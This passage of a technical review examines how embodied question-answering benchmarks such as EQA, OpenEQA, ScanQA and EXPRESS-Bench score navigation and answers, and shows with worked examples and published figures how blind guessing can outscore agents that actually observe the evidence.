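To measure retention, Pandey and colleagues turned the frames from each reference route into a written record of rooms and objects, then applied their fixed rules to it. With their improved record, the rules could answer 37.4% of the questions. A model trained to read the same record scored 75.9%, but one trained without any record scored 64.8%. Much of the higher score therefore comes from learned guessing, although a trained model may also find evidence that the rules miss.

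The companion study tested whether models used the record by replacing it with one from a different episode. One model received the record both as text and as a graph fed in through a separate encoder. Replacing the text lowered its accuracy by 16.4 points, so it relied on the text. Replacing the graph changed whether 12 of its 800 answers were right, about as many as a simple re-run, so the test found no sign that the model used the graph.

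Forgetting also lowers the scores of the strongest explorers. In *Seeking in Space*, the exploring models keep only the first picture and the eight most recent ones, while the random walk normally keeps every picture. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol beat the random walk by only 3.9 and 6.9 points. When Liu and colleagues limited the random walk to recent pictures as well, the strongest models beat it by 12 to 26 points. These models chose where to look much better than chance, but had often lost the pictures by the time they answered.

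## What success, step and text-overlap metrics measure

Garg and colleagues needed a log of every object in every picture to trace answers back to frames. Most evaluations rely on simpler scores that measure whether the agent reached an object, how far it travelled, and how closely its answer matches a reference answer. An agent can do well on all three by guessing, and can do badly even when it looks.

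### Reaching the target

The success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent stops close enough to a target:

SR = (1/N) Σ_i S_i

Here N is the number of episodes, and S_i is 1 if the agent succeeded in episode i and 0 otherwise. In *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018) recommend counting an episode as a success only if the agent declares that it has finished, because an agent may pass the target without recognizing it. They also recommend measuring distance along the shortest walkable path, so that an object on the other side of a wall doesn't count as near.

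Under the rule about finishing, an agent gets no credit for stumbling on the target, but it can still reach the target and then ignore it. For example, an agent could walk up to the kettle, stop half a metre away with its camera facing the wall, and answer "the kitchen" because kettles are usually there. Its success score would be 1, although it never saw the kettle. Garg and colleagues rule out this case by also requiring the target to be in view. An agent that meets this requirement could still ignore what it sees and answer from the wording of the question.

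The required distance varies between papers. Anderson and colleagues suggest twice the width of the agent's body, which is 0.4 metres in some of their test scenarios. Garg and colleagues use 1.5 metres. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) gives 3 metres as the usual threshold for agents that follow written directions. With a 3-metre threshold, an agent can succeed from the hallway without seeing the kettle if the kitchen door is close by.

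An agent can also see the evidence and still fail at navigation. In the houses that Garg and colleagues use, the simulator can log an object as visible from up to 6 metres away, four times the distance required for success. An agent could see a distant kettle through the kitchen door, answer correctly and score 0 for navigation.

### Distance to the target

Das and colleagues report distances instead of a single pass mark. If d_t is the agent's walking distance from the object after t actions, and T is the last action, their three measures are

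final distance = d_T

change in distance = d_0 − d_T

smallest distance = min_t d_t

They also report how often the agent ends in the object's room, how often it ever enters that room, and how often it chooses to stop before running out of actions. For answers, they report the mean rank of the correct answer in the agent's list of 172, where lower is better. These are the results for agents that started 30 actions from the object:

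| Navigator | Final distance | Smallest distance | Ended in the right room | Mean rank of correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive, without the question | 2.72 m | 1.01 m | 49% | 3.56 |
| Reactive, with the question | 2.27 m | 1.09 m | 51% | 3.54 |
| LSTM, without the question | 2.37 m | 1.06 m | 53% | 3.07 |
| LSTM, with the question | 2.23 m | 0.97 m | 53% | 3.39 |
| PACMAN, imitation only | 1.50 m | 1.42 m | 54% | 3.13 |
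| PACMAN, with reinforcement learning | 2.19 m | 0.93 m | 56% | 2.99 |

The reactive navigators choose each move from the last few frames, while the LSTM navigators have a memory. The LSTM navigator in the third row didn't receive the question, so it couldn't know what to look for. It ended 0.74 metres farther from the object than it started. Yet its answers ranked slightly better than those of the imitation-trained PACMAN, which finished closest, and better than the 3.21 that the answering module achieved with frames from the shortest path. (The answering module did receive the question.)

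Differences of a few tenths in rank may be noise, since the same LSTM navigator ranked the correct answer lower from 10 actions away, at 3.35, than from 30. From 10 actions away, the agents that finished closer also tended to rank the correct answer higher. But in Das and colleagues' results from 30 actions away, a difference of nearly a metre in final distance barely predicted which agent would answer better.

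An agent can score well on smallest distance to the object because of a view it no longer has when it answers. PACMAN with reinforcement learning came within 0.93 metres of the object on average but ended 2.19 metres away. Each step covers at most 0.25 metres, so moving that far back takes more than five steps, and the answering module reads only the last five frames. The "oracle success rate" in the navigation survey has the same weakness, because it counts an episode as a success if the agent came close enough at any time.

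A program can get a good mean rank without using what the agent saw. The questions in EQA v1 involve only seven types of room. If a program recognised that a question about an object's location asks for a room, and listed those seven first in random order, the correct room would have an average rank of 4 out of 172.

### SPL and the length of the route

Success rate gives the same credit to a direct route and a long search. To distinguish them, Anderson and colleagues introduced SPL, or success weighted by path length:

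SPL = (1/N) Σ_i S_i · ℓ_i / max(p_i, ℓ_i)

Here ℓ_i is the shortest distance from the start to the target, and p_i is the distance the agent travelled. An agent that takes the shortest route but succeeds in half its episodes has an SPL of 0.5. So does an agent that always succeeds but travels twice as far as necessary.

Suppose the kettle is in the kitchen, 8 metres away. One agent goes straight there because kettles are usually in kitchens, and its SPL is 1. Another checks the study on the way, travels 12 metres and scores 0.67. It is reasonable for the first agent to score higher, because using a prior to decide where to look saves time. But the first agent would get the same SPL if it ignored the kettle after reaching it.

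*ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) lists known problems with SPL. SPL doesn't penalise an agent for turning in place. Its average varies a lot between samples of episodes because success is binary. Scores aren't comparable across datasets with different route lengths, since a one-metre detour lowers the score to 0.67 on a two-metre route but only to 0.95 on a 20-metre route.

For EQA, it helps that an agent can turn to look around a room without losing points. Penalizing longer routes is more of a problem. An agent in a small flat could lose a third of its score by walking around a table to see what is behind it, even if it can't answer the question without that view.

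SPL works well for comparing navigators, its original purpose. *SuperNav-1.5* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test a navigation system that keeps a map between visits. When the robot returned to a home and started from a new position, the map from its earlier visit raised SPL from 0.4364 to 0.5022 and success from 78% to 82%. On another benchmark, where the robot has to find objects that meet a request, the new system's SPL was 0.3867, compared with 0.1801 for its predecessor. Their success rates were almost the same, at 61.0% and 59.5%, so success rate alone would not have shown most of the improvement.

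These figures include a few successes in which the agent did not reach the target. In one of the paper's tests, three of the 120 targets can't be reached on the simulator's map. Guo and colleagues count these episodes as successes with an SPL of 1, which accounts for 2.5 points of the 80% success rate they report.

### OpenEQA's efficiency score

Since SPL ignores the answer, Majumdar and colleagues adapted it for the active setting of OpenEQA by replacing success with correctness:

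E = (1/N) Σ_i (σ_i − 1)/4 · l_i / max(p_i, l_i) × 100%

The language model that judges the answers gives each one a mark σ_i from 1 to 5, so (σ_i − 1)/4 runs from 0 to 1. p_i is the number of time steps the agent took, and l_i is the number in a reference path that shows enough to answer the question. The formula counts steps instead of metres, so turning to look around lowers the score.

An agent that answers at once takes no steps, so p_i is 0 and the path term is l_i / l_i, or 1. It gets full credit for efficiency on every question. The efficiency score of a blind model therefore equals its correctness score:

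| Agent | Correctness | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Blind GPT-4 | 35.5 | 35.5 (calculated from the formula) |
| GPT-4 with image captions | 38.1 | 7.0 (reported) |
| GPT-4V | 41.8 | 7.5 (reported) |

Majumdar and colleagues leave the blind model's efficiency blank, so the 35.5 is calculated rather than taken from their paper. The omission is understandable, since the score is meant to compare agents that explore. But a developer who optimised this score would find that the best available strategy was to stay still and guess.

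GPT-4V's efficiency is about 18% of its correctness, so even if it had answered every question perfectly after exploring in the same way, its efficiency would have been only about 18, half the blind model's score. At its actual correctness of 41.8, GPT-4V would have needed paths no more than about 18% longer than the reference paths to beat the blind model.

Majumdar and colleagues expected these agents to score low on efficiency because they explored exhaustively. An agent that answered as well as people do, with a correctness score of 85.1, could take up to 2.4 times as many steps as the reference path and still score higher on efficiency than the blind model. The efficiency score is therefore more useful for accurate agents that use the question to guide their search.

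The score can also differ for identical guesses. Some of the agents that used GPT-4 with captions or object lists declined to answer up to 55% of the time, and a blind model's guess replaced each refusal. If a guess earned full path credit for a blind model, the same guess would earn only a fraction of that credit for an agent that had first searched the house and found nothing.

The efficiency score can't exceed 100%, because max(p_i, l_i) is never smaller than l_i. Majumdar and colleagues nevertheless state that a higher score is theoretically possible, because the reference paths come from a scripted explorer and are not the shortest possible. Under the formula, an agent that finds the kettle in ten steps gets the same path credit as one that takes the full length of the reference path, or one that doesn't move. Removing the limit wouldn't help, because dividing by the number of steps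 would reward an immediate guess even more.

A simple step count has the same problem and doesn't correct for wrong answers. It is useful for comparing agents that all found the evidence, but otherwise the agent that gives up first looks the most efficient.

### How text-overlap scores work

To score free-text answers, a program compares them with reference answers. Most of the common scores come from machine translation, summarisation and image captioning. *ScanQA* (2021), which introduced a set of questions about 3D scans of rooms, reports exact match, BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and CIDEr, among others. *Spatial-MLLM* (2025) describes these overlap scores as standard practice for ScanQA. Researchers normally use exact match for SQA3D, where most answers are a word or two, and *3DZip* (2026) still does.

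Exact match scores an answer 1 if it is the same as the reference answer, usually after small changes such as converting both to lowercase, and 0 otherwise. *3D Question Answering* (2021) uses it as the main score because it suits single-word answers. The paper adds METEOR because more than a quarter of the answers in its dataset are longer than one word.

BLEU measures how much of the answer also appears in the reference. For an answer of c words and a reference of r words,

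BLEU-1 = B × (matched words / c)

B is a penalty for short answers, equal to exp(1 − r/c) if the answer is shorter than the reference and 1 otherwise. BLEU-2, BLEU-3 and BLEU-4 also count matching sequences of two, three and four words.

ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. If that series has L words, then P = L/c, R = L/r and

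ROUGE-L = 2PR / (P + R)

(Some programs give R slightly more weight.)

METEOR can match word stems and synonyms as well as identical words. In its original form, with P and R now calculated from the m matched words, it is

METEOR = 10PR / (R + 9P) × (1 − 0.5 × (k/m)³)

where k is the number of unbroken runs that the matched words form. It thus favours answers that cover most of the reference in the same order.

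CIDEr compares sequences of one to four words and gives more weight to those that are rare across the dataset's reference answers, so matching "kettle" counts for more than matching "the".

### A wrong guess with a higher score

Suppose someone asks where the kettle is in two houses. In the first, it is on the kitchen counter beside the stove. In the second, it is on the desk in the study. One agent looks in both houses and describes what it sees in its own words. The other gives the same stock answer each time without looking:

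| Reference answer | Agent's answer | Looked? | Correct? | Exact match | BLEU-1 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on the kitchen counter | beside the stove | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| on the kitchen counter | on the kitchen counter | No | Yes | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| on the desk in the study | study desk | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| on the desk in the study | on the kitchen counter | No | No | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.32 |

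In the first house, the guess scores higher on every metric because it happens to use the reference's wording. In the second, the guess is wrong but still gets higher overlap scores than the correct answer, because it shares "on the" with the reference and is closer to it in length. The correct answer, "study desk", contains the two words that matter, but in the opposite order and without the rest of the reference phrase.

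CIDEr would probably reverse the result in the second house, because "on" and "the" are common in answers about location and would get little weight. CIDEr can't be calculated from one pair, since its weights depend on the whole dataset. It would still score the guess higher in the first house. Several reference answers for each question would also help, since one might mention the stove, but they would give a stock phrase more chances to match.

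### Blind scores on ScanQA and SQA3D

Singh, Pavlakos and Stamoulis (2024), in *Evaluating Zero-Shot GPT-4V Performance on 3D Visual Question Answering Benchmarks*, measured how well guesses score. They gave GPT-4 the 4,675 questions in ScanQA's validation set and some example questions and answers from its training set. A blind version received nothing else. Two sighted versions also received descriptions of the room that GPT-4V had written from rendered images. For one of these, GPT-4V also had a list of the room's objects from the benchmark's labels when writing the descriptions.

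| System | Exact match | BLEU-1 | ROUGE-L | METEOR | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind GPT-4 | 14.59 | 28.70 | 30.92 | 13.54 | 53.59 |
| GPT-4 with descriptions | 10.05 | 16.28 | 20.03 | 8.75 | 34.22 |
| GPT-4 with descriptions based on the object list | 18.01 | 24.49 | 33.43 | 14.23 | 58.32 |
| ScanQA's own model, trained on the dataset | 21.05 | 30.24 | 33.33 | 13.14 | 64.86 |

The blind model beat the first sighted version on every score. On METEOR, it also beat all nine trained models in the comparison, including ScanQA's own, although each of them received some view of the room. On BLEU-1, it beat both sighted versions of GPT-4, including the one with the object list.

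Wording partly explains the first sighted version's low scores. Singh and colleagues found that GPT-4V often used a common word such as "couch" where the benchmark's label was "divan", so a correct answer could lose points for its vocabulary. But the descriptions were also poor, particularly for small objects. Even when a language model scored the answers by meaning instead of wording, the three GPT-4 versions ranked in the same order as under exact match and ROUGE-L, with the first sighted version last.

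The same change can also raise one score and lower another. When Singh and colleagues put 20 questions in each request instead of one, the ROUGE-L score of the version with the object list fell from 33.43 to 30.18, but its BLEU-1 score rose from 24.49 to 25.81. BLEU-4 was too unstable to be useful. Four runs with the same settings gave BLEU-4 scores of 1.46, 2.21, 0.00 and 2.04, probably because so few answers share four consecutive words with a reference. Exact match stayed between 16.90% and 17.33% in those runs.

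Even people often fail to produce the reference wording that exact match requires. Singh and colleagues quote a human score of 51.6% on ScanQA's test set. When a correct answer from observation has about an even chance of scoring 0, knowing the typical phrasing can raise a score as much as seeing the room.

ScanQA also reports EM@10, which counts a question as correct if any of a model's ten most likely answers matches. On its validation set, the trained model in the table scored 21.05% with one answer and 51.23% with ten. In a separate test, allowing ten answers raised scores on two question types from around 40% to about 90%. Ten guesses cover most of the likely answers to a question about a colour or a small number, so a high EM@10 is weak evidence that the model used what it observed.

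Exact match works better where the answers are short and fixed, but it doesn't remove the language prior. *SQA3D* (2022) reports that a blind model scored 43.65% on its test set, and *Situational Awareness Matters in 3D Vision Language Reasoning* (2024) reports 47.2% for SQA3D's own sighted model. Both models scored 69.5% on one of the six question types. Exact match marked the answers correctly, but most of the right ones were available without the scan.

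These results are from 2024 or earlier, and newer models follow formatting instructions better. A search found no 2025 or 2026 study that compares overlap scores with human ratings on ScanQA or SQA3D, though one may exist. In Singh and colleagues' data, ROUGE-L roughly followed the language model's judgements. This suggests it can still detect large differences in quality, but their comparison covers only one blind model and a few versions of one sighted system.

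### What current papers report

These metrics are still in wide use. *Embodied Arena* (2025), a leaderboard that combines 22 benchmarks, uses exact match for some question sets, BLEU, ROUGE and CIDEr for others, and language-model judges for OpenEQA. It scores navigation by success rate and SPL on separate benchmarks. A model's navigation and answering scores therefore come from different episodes, so comparing them can't show whether the model based its answers on what it found on its route.

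Guo and colleagues test both abilities in the same episodes. Their system explored simulated homes and answered 131 of 150 questions correctly (87.33%). Scoring is strict. A list of items must be complete, an ordered list must be in the right order, and synonyms get no credit. Half of the questions are single-choice, and most of the rest ask for a whole number or a yes or no. Exact match is a sensible choice for answers like these, because it rarely rejects a correct answer for using a synonym, such as "divan" for "couch".

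However, the paper gives no blind control. It compares the system with five others:

| System | Correct |
|---|---|
| SuperNav-1.5 | 87.33% |
| SuperNav | 81.33% |
| FAST-EQA | 55.33% |
| 3D-Mem | 32.67% |
| GraphEQA | 28.00% |
| Uni-NaVid | 22.00% |

Random guessing would score nearly as well as the last system. If each of the 76 single-choice questions had four options, guessing on these and the 18 yes/no questions would give about 28 correct answers, or 19% of the full set, even if every numerical answer were wrong.

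Guessing probably doesn't explain most of the 87.33%. All the systems except Uni-NaVid used the same reasoning model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and three of them scored between 28% and 55%. If that model could answer most of the questions from the text alone, those three should have scored higher. But this comparison can't replace a blind test, because a system scored 0 on any question where it ran out of time or never gave an answer. Some of the weaker systems may have failed to answer questions they could have guessed.

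The missing control matters more for the gap between the top two systems, which is only nine questions. Guo and colleagues attribute the gap to better collection and retention of evidence. This is plausible, since their navigation results also improved, but a gap this small could also be chance. Running GPT-6.1 Sol on the 150 questions without a robot or simulator would show which questions need observation, and the researchers could then compare the two systems on those.

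### One question, three agents

An invented episode shows how poorly the metrics can reflect what an agent saw. The question is "Where is the kettle?" and the reference answer is "on the kitchen counter". The kettle is 8 metres from the start, and the reference path has 60 steps. The agent succeeds if it stops within 1 metre of the kettle.

- The first agent answers "on the kitchen counter" without moving.
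- The second agent takes the shortest route to the counter in 40 steps and stops half a metre from the kettle, but a bread bin hides it the whole time. It also answers "on the kitchen counter".
- The third agent checks the study, then sees the kettle from the hallway outside the kitchen, 3 metres away. It stops there after 75 steps and answers "beside the stove", which is also true.

For OpenEQA's efficiency score, the table assumes that the language model gives all three answers full marks:

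| Metric | Answers at once | Arrives but never sees it | Sees it from the hallway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Final distance | 8 m | 0.5 m | 3 m |
| Change in distance | 0 m | 7.5 m | 5 m |
| Smallest distance | 8 m | 0.5 m | 3 m |
| Ended in the right room | No | Yes | No |
| SPL | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Steps | 0 | 40 | 75 |
| OpenEQA efficiency | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Exact match | 1 | 1 | 0 |
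| BLEU-1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| ROUGE-L | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| METEOR | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.13 |
| Kettle ever in view | No | No | Yes |

The only agent that saw the kettle doesn't get the best score on any metric. The second agent, which guessed, gets the best or joint best score on every metric except the number of steps.

I chose the details to produce this result, but in practice an agent that gets close to an object usually sees it. Reporting navigation and accuracy together can also expose guessing, as it did for the agent that reached no target in 200 episodes but answered 45.5% of the questions correctly. In this episode, it would raise suspicion about the first agent, which never left the start, and the third, which stopped too far away to count as a success, but not about the second.

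## LLM judges, and scores that check the answer against the observations

In the example of the three agents, exact match scored "beside the stove" 0 because the reference answer was "on the kitchen counter". A person would probably accept both. OpenEQA therefore uses a language model to score answers by meaning. This solves much of the problem with wording, but the language model isn't given the agent's observations.

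### How LLM-Match works

Majumdar and colleagues call their score LLM-Match. GPT-4 receives each question with the reference answer and the agent's answer, and returns a mark σ from 1 (wrong) to 5 (correct). The score is the average of (σ − 1)/4 over all questions, so marks of 1 to 5 count as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%.

Questions about an object's location often have several correct answers, so the researchers collected four more answers to each of these questions and added them to the prompt. If one of them mentions the stove, "beside the stove" should get full marks. If none does, GPT-4 has to score how close the answer is with no information about where the stove is.

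In one of the prompt's three worked examples, the question is who is standing at the table, the reference answer is "woman", and the response "Jessica" gets a 3. An agent that made up a name could therefore get half credit.

### Agreement with human raters

To test GPT-4's marks, Majumdar and colleagues collected 300 answers, 100 each from blind LLaMA-2, GPT-4V and people. Four raters marked them without knowing their source, using instructions similar to GPT-4's. The rank correlation between GPT-4's marks and the raters' was 0.909, and the raters' correlations with one another were 0.91 to 0.93, so GPT-4 agreed with the raters almost as well as they agreed among themselves.

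This is good evidence that LLM-Match measures correctness. The mix of sources may have raised the correlation a little, since rankings are easier to agree on when the answers range from blind guesses to human ones. On GPT-4V's answers alone, the correlation was 0.88. The choice of judge mattered more, as GPT-3.5 reached only 0.61 and LLaMA-2 only 0.63 on those same answers.

The agreement between GPT-4 and the human raters doesn't measure grounding, because the raters, like GPT-4, compared one text with another. A third of the answers came from blind LLaMA-2, which received no images, so none of those answers was grounded. Blind LLaMA-2 scores about 28 on the benchmark, so GPT-4 and the raters presumably both gave some of its guesses good marks, and each such case counted as agreement.

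Newer judges often have the same limitation. *Embodied4C* (Sohn, Dillitzer and colleagues, 2025) tests models on questions about driving, drone flight and robot arms. In its scoring formula, GPT-5 marks each free-form answer by comparing it only with the reference answer, although the paper describes the score as measuring "correct, grounded answers".

### Guesses in place of refusals

LLM-Match treats a refusal to answer as a wrong answer. An agent that searches the house, finds no kettle and admits it therefore scores lower on average than one that guesses. Majumdar and colleagues tried to make their sighted agents guess by changing the prompts, but this didn't work. That is why they had a language model detect refusals and substituted a blind model's guesses in all their main results. The supplement also gives scores without these replacements:

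| Agent | Tours, with guesses | Tours, without | Active, with guesses | Active, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind GPT-4 | 33.5 | – | 35.5 | – |
| GPT-4 with image captions | 43.6 | 29.3 | 38.1 | 23.7 |
| GPT-4 with ConceptGraphs | 36.5 | 18.5 | 34.4 | 12.4 |
| GPT-4 with Sparse Voxel Maps | 38.9 | 27.3 | 34.2 | 21.2 |
| LLaMA-2 with image captions | 36.7 | 36.2 | 30.9 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4V | 49.5 | 46.7 | 41.8 | 40.6 |

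ConceptGraphs and Sparse Voxel Maps each turn frames into a list of objects with positions. On recorded tours, the three agents that combined GPT-4 with captions or object lists refused 36% to 55% of the questions. All three beat blind GPT-4 on recorded tours when its guesses replaced their refusals, but scored below it in both the recorded and active settings without those guesses. In the active setting, the guesses supplied 21.9 of the ConceptGraphs agent's 34.4 points, nearly two thirds.

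GPT-4V refused just 12% of questions on recorded tours, so replacing those refusals with guesses added only 2.8 points to its score. The guesses therefore scored about 23 on average (2.8 / 0.12). Blind GPT-4 scored 33.5 over the whole benchmark, so the questions GPT-4V refused seem to have been harder than usual to guess.

A low score without replacements isn't necessarily a fault. If none of the captions mentions a kettle, an agent that is supposed to report what it saw is right to refuse a question about one. The replacements hide this behaviour, and counting refusals as wrong penalises it. Reporting how often an agent answers, and how well it does when it answers, would be more informative. On recorded tours, GPT-4V answers 88% of the time and scores about 53 when it does.

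Leaving out missing answers can also distort an average. *ReEXplore* calculates LLM-Match only over questions that have both a valid answer and a mark. If an agent tends to give no valid answer to hard questions, this raises its score.

### A second mark for grounding

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Destination*, give the judge an image as well. Their benchmark, EXPRESS-Bench, has 2,044 questions about scanned homes, which agents explore in a simulator. A VLM receives the question, the reference answer, the agent's answer and the agent's final view, and gives two marks. The first is for correctness, σ, from 1 to 5. The second is for grounding, δ:

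- 1 if the view is relevant to the question and the answer describes it accurately
- 0.5 if the view is relevant but the answer describes it wrongly
- 0 if the view is irrelevant and the agent made the answer up, even if the answer is correct

They call the combined measure Exploration-Answer Consistency. The score is the average product of the two marks, divided by 5:

C = (1/N) Σ_i σ_i δ_i / 5 × 100%

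Jiang and colleagues compare this with OpenEQA's marking on four examples. The percentages show what each result is worth on its own benchmark's scale:

| Question | Reference answer | Agent's answer | OpenEQA | EXPRESS-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the kitchen cabinets white? | Yes | Yes | 5 (100%) | 5 × 1 (100%) |
| Is the artwork on the living room wall colourful? | Yes | Yes | 5 (100%) | 5 × 0 (0%) |
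| Is there a lamp on the table near the living room wall? | No | Yes | 1 (0%) | 1 × 0.5 (10%) |
| Did I close the living room curtains? | No | Yes | 1 (0%) | 1 × 0 (0%) |

The second row is the case that LLM-Match misses. The agent is right about the artwork, but its final view doesn't show it.

### Scores with and without the grounding mark

Jiang and colleagues also report scores without the grounding mark, which is equivalent to setting δ to 1 for every answer. The last column below converts these to OpenEQA's scale:

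| Agent | Without grounding mark | With grounding mark | Without, on OpenEQA's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind GPT-4 | 58.96 | – | 48.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, frames from the correct route | 58.37 | – | 48.0 |
| Random exploration | 62.75 | 36.95 | 53.4 |
| Frontier exploration | 60.24 | 38.60 | 50.3 |
| Goal-oriented exploration | 63.34 | 38.54 | 54.2 |
| Fine-EQA | 63.95 | 40.55 | 54.9 |
| People | 83.99 | – | 80.0 |

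In frontier exploration, the agent heads for the edge of the area it has explored. In goal-oriented exploration, it moves at random until it finds a room relevant to the question, then searches that room. Fine-EQA, the researchers' own method, combines frontier exploration with a search of relevant rooms.

Without the grounding mark, Fine-EQA beats random exploration by 1.2 points and blind GPT-4 by 5. These gaps might suggest that it hardly matters where an agent goes or whether it moves at all. The grounding mark lowers every exploring agent's score by 36% to 41%. Random exploration loses the most and falls from third to last among the four. Fine-EQA's lead over it grows to 3.6 points, which is still small for a method that uses the question to decide where to search.

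The last column converts scores because the two benchmarks treat wrong answers differently. OpenEQA subtracts 1 from the mark before dividing by 4, so a completely wrong answer scores 0%. EXPRESS-Bench divides the mark by 5, so without the grounding mark a completely wrong answer scores 20%. Blind GPT-4's 58.96 corresponds to an average mark of 2.948, which is (2.948 − 1)/4, or 48.7%, on OpenEQA's scale.

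This is still well above the 33.5 that blind GPT-4 scored on OpenEQA's recorded tours. The questions in EXPRESS-Bench may be easier to guess, or its judge may give higher scores to similar answers.

The scores with the grounding mark can't be converted exactly because Jiang and colleagues don't report the average value of δ. Based on the two published scores, Fine-EQA's converted score would be between 32 and 41.

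Later papers don't always use the grounding mark. *FAST-EQA* reports 68.7 on EXPRESS-Bench and compares it with Fine-EQA's score without the mark, 63.95. The paper's table leaves out the relevant baseline for that comparison, blind GPT-4's 58.96.

### What the final view can and can't show

The grounding mark depends only on the agent's last view. This suits the agents that Jiang and colleagues tested, because those agents also answer from that view, but it would be unfair to an agent with a memory. Suppose such an agent sees the kettle in the study, walks back to the hallway and answers "the study". Its answer is grounded in what it saw, but would probably get a 0 because the final view shows only the hallway.

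The opposite mistake is harder to fix. Suppose an agent always answers "yes, they are white" to questions about kitchen cabinets, and happens to stop in front of some white ones. Its answer gets 5 × 1 because the view supports it, although the agent would have said the same in front of green cabinets. The mark doesn't test whether a different view would have changed the answer.

Researchers could measure how much credit comes from such coincidences by giving the judge Fine-EQA's final views with blind GPT-4's answers in place of Fine-EQA's own. Any points these answers earned would come from guesses that happened to match the view.

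Fine-EQA also stopped far from the evidence, on average 6.43 metres from where the question's image was taken. The reference routes average 6.6 metres, so on average it ended almost as far from that place as it had started. Some of the evidence may be visible from elsewhere, and a few very long distances could raise the average. But a score of 40.55 from so far away is a reason to check the judge's marks by hand.

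### Questions written from the target image

Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write questions and answers from the image at the end of each reference route, and people then removed or corrected the bad ones. This method favours questions about things that are present, as happened when crowd workers wrote the VQA questions. One question asks whether there is a window on the landing that provides natural light, and the answer is yes. Another asks how to heat food in the kitchen, and the answer is to use the microwave.

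Jiang and colleagues warn that naming a room in the question helps a model guess the answer. Yet most of their published examples name one, partly because the question would otherwise be ambiguous in a home with several lamps or windows. By their count, 9.7% of their questions are ambiguous, compared with 62.3% in OpenEQA. A question that identifies an object more precisely also reveals more about the likely answer.

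GPT-4o-mini also decides when Fine-EQA should stop, and then answers the question. There is little sign that Fine-EQA gains an advantage from using the same model that wrote the questions. It scored 40.55 with GPT-4o-mini, and 39.88 and 40.02 with two other models in its place.

### How reliable the judge is

According to the paper's formula, the grounding mark depends on the question, the agent's answer and the image. But the judge's prompt also includes the reference answer, and the judge gives both marks in a single response. A judge that has just read in both answers that the artwork is colourful may be more likely to find colourful artwork in a blurred corner of the image. The prompt contains seven worked examples for the correctness mark and none for the grounding mark.

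Its rule for absent objects is also unclear. The judge is supposed to give a 0 if the object in question isn't in the image. Taken literally, this penalises an agent that looks around a bedroom and correctly reports that there is no mirror. The judge doesn't seem to apply the rule literally, since the false answer about the lamp got a 0.5.

The judge is a VLM, so it may share the faults it is meant to detect. If an agent counted four legs on the five-legged puma from the test by Vo and colleagues, a judge with the same bias could find that the picture supported the answer. The error would be worst where the prior is strongest, which is also where a grounding check is most needed.

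The obvious way to test the judge's grounding marks is to compare them with marks given by people, as Majumdar and colleagues did for correctness. Jiang and colleagues report no such test, and a search found none by anyone else, though one may exist. They did ask a second VLM how confident it was that each agent's final view was enough to answer the question. Its average confidence was 0.59 for Fine-EQA and 0.55 for random exploration. This agrees with the ranking, but the difference is small and the check relies on another model of the same kind.

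I would therefore take the large drop from 62.75 to 36.95 as a sign that many correct answers lacked visible support, but I would not rely on the exact size of the drop or on a ranking based on differences of one or two points.

### Grounded efficiency in Prune-Then-Plan

*Prune-Then-Plan* (Frahm, Patel and colleagues, 2025) uses the grounding mark on EXPRESS-Bench and OpenEQA. Its agent asks a VLM to rate the places it could explore next, discards the unpromising ones and goes to the nearest of the rest. This stops the agent from walking back and forth when the VLM's ratings change from step to step.

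They also use the grounded score to calculate efficiency, so an ungrounded answer gets no credit for a short route. This largely fixes the flaw in OpenEQA's efficiency score that let a blind model get full credit for standing still. An agent that answers "the kitchen" from the hallway would now score 0, unless the judge decided that the agent's view of the hallway supported the answer.

| Method | OpenEQA, grounded score | OpenEQA, grounded efficiency | EXPRESS-Bench, grounded score | EXPRESS-Bench, grounded efficiency |
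|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-EQA | 25.7 | 19.5 | 38.0 | 20.0 |
| 3D-Mem | 29.2 | 24.7 | 37.8 | 25.6 |
| Prune-Then-Plan | 34.3 | 29.1 | 39.5 | 25.7 |

Prune-Then-Plan is clearly ahead on OpenEQA, though with only 184 questions, some of its five-point lead over 3D-Mem could be chance. The differences on EXPRESS-Bench are small. In a separate test on that benchmark, an agent that always went to the nearest unexplored area, whatever the question, scored 36.93, while the full method scored 39.54. Choosing a good route seems to matter less on EXPRESS-Bench.

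These scores are much lower than earlier ones on OpenEQA, where Fine-EQA, for example, had scored 43.27 with the ordinary judge. But Frahm and colleagues also changed both the answering model and the judge, and they don't report scores without the grounding mark, so the drop can't be attributed to ungrounded answers. Their agents use Qwen2.5-VL and their judge is Qwen3-VL, a newer model from the same family, so the two are more likely to share some priors.

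### Hiding the answer from the judge

*EviSeek* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) fixes two of these problems. Its judge, GPT-5.5, receives all the images the agent had when it answered, instead of just the last one. It doesn't receive the agent's answer, so a confident or correct answer can't influence the mark. It decides only whether the images contain decisive evidence (1), relevant but inconclusive evidence (0.5) or no decisive evidence (0). The judge does receive the reference answer, which may still lead it to find the evidence it expects.

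Li and colleagues combine this mark with whether the answer was correct, which gives four quantities:

| | Evidence in the images | Evidence missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer** | Supported and correct | Correct without visible support |
| **Wrong answer** | Wrong despite the evidence | Wrong without visible support |

A mark of 0.5 counts half towards each column. The second row distinguishes a failure to use the evidence from a failure to gather or keep it. A product like σ × δ gives low scores in both cases.

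They tested this on 3,436 questions from ESI-Bench, where agents can move objects as well as look at them. Before exploring, their agent lists the evidence it needs, and it keeps the images that provide that evidence. With Qwen3-VL-32B, it answered 52.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.6% for the benchmark's standard agent. Accuracy weighted by visual support also rose, which suggests the improvement didn't come only from lucky guesses.

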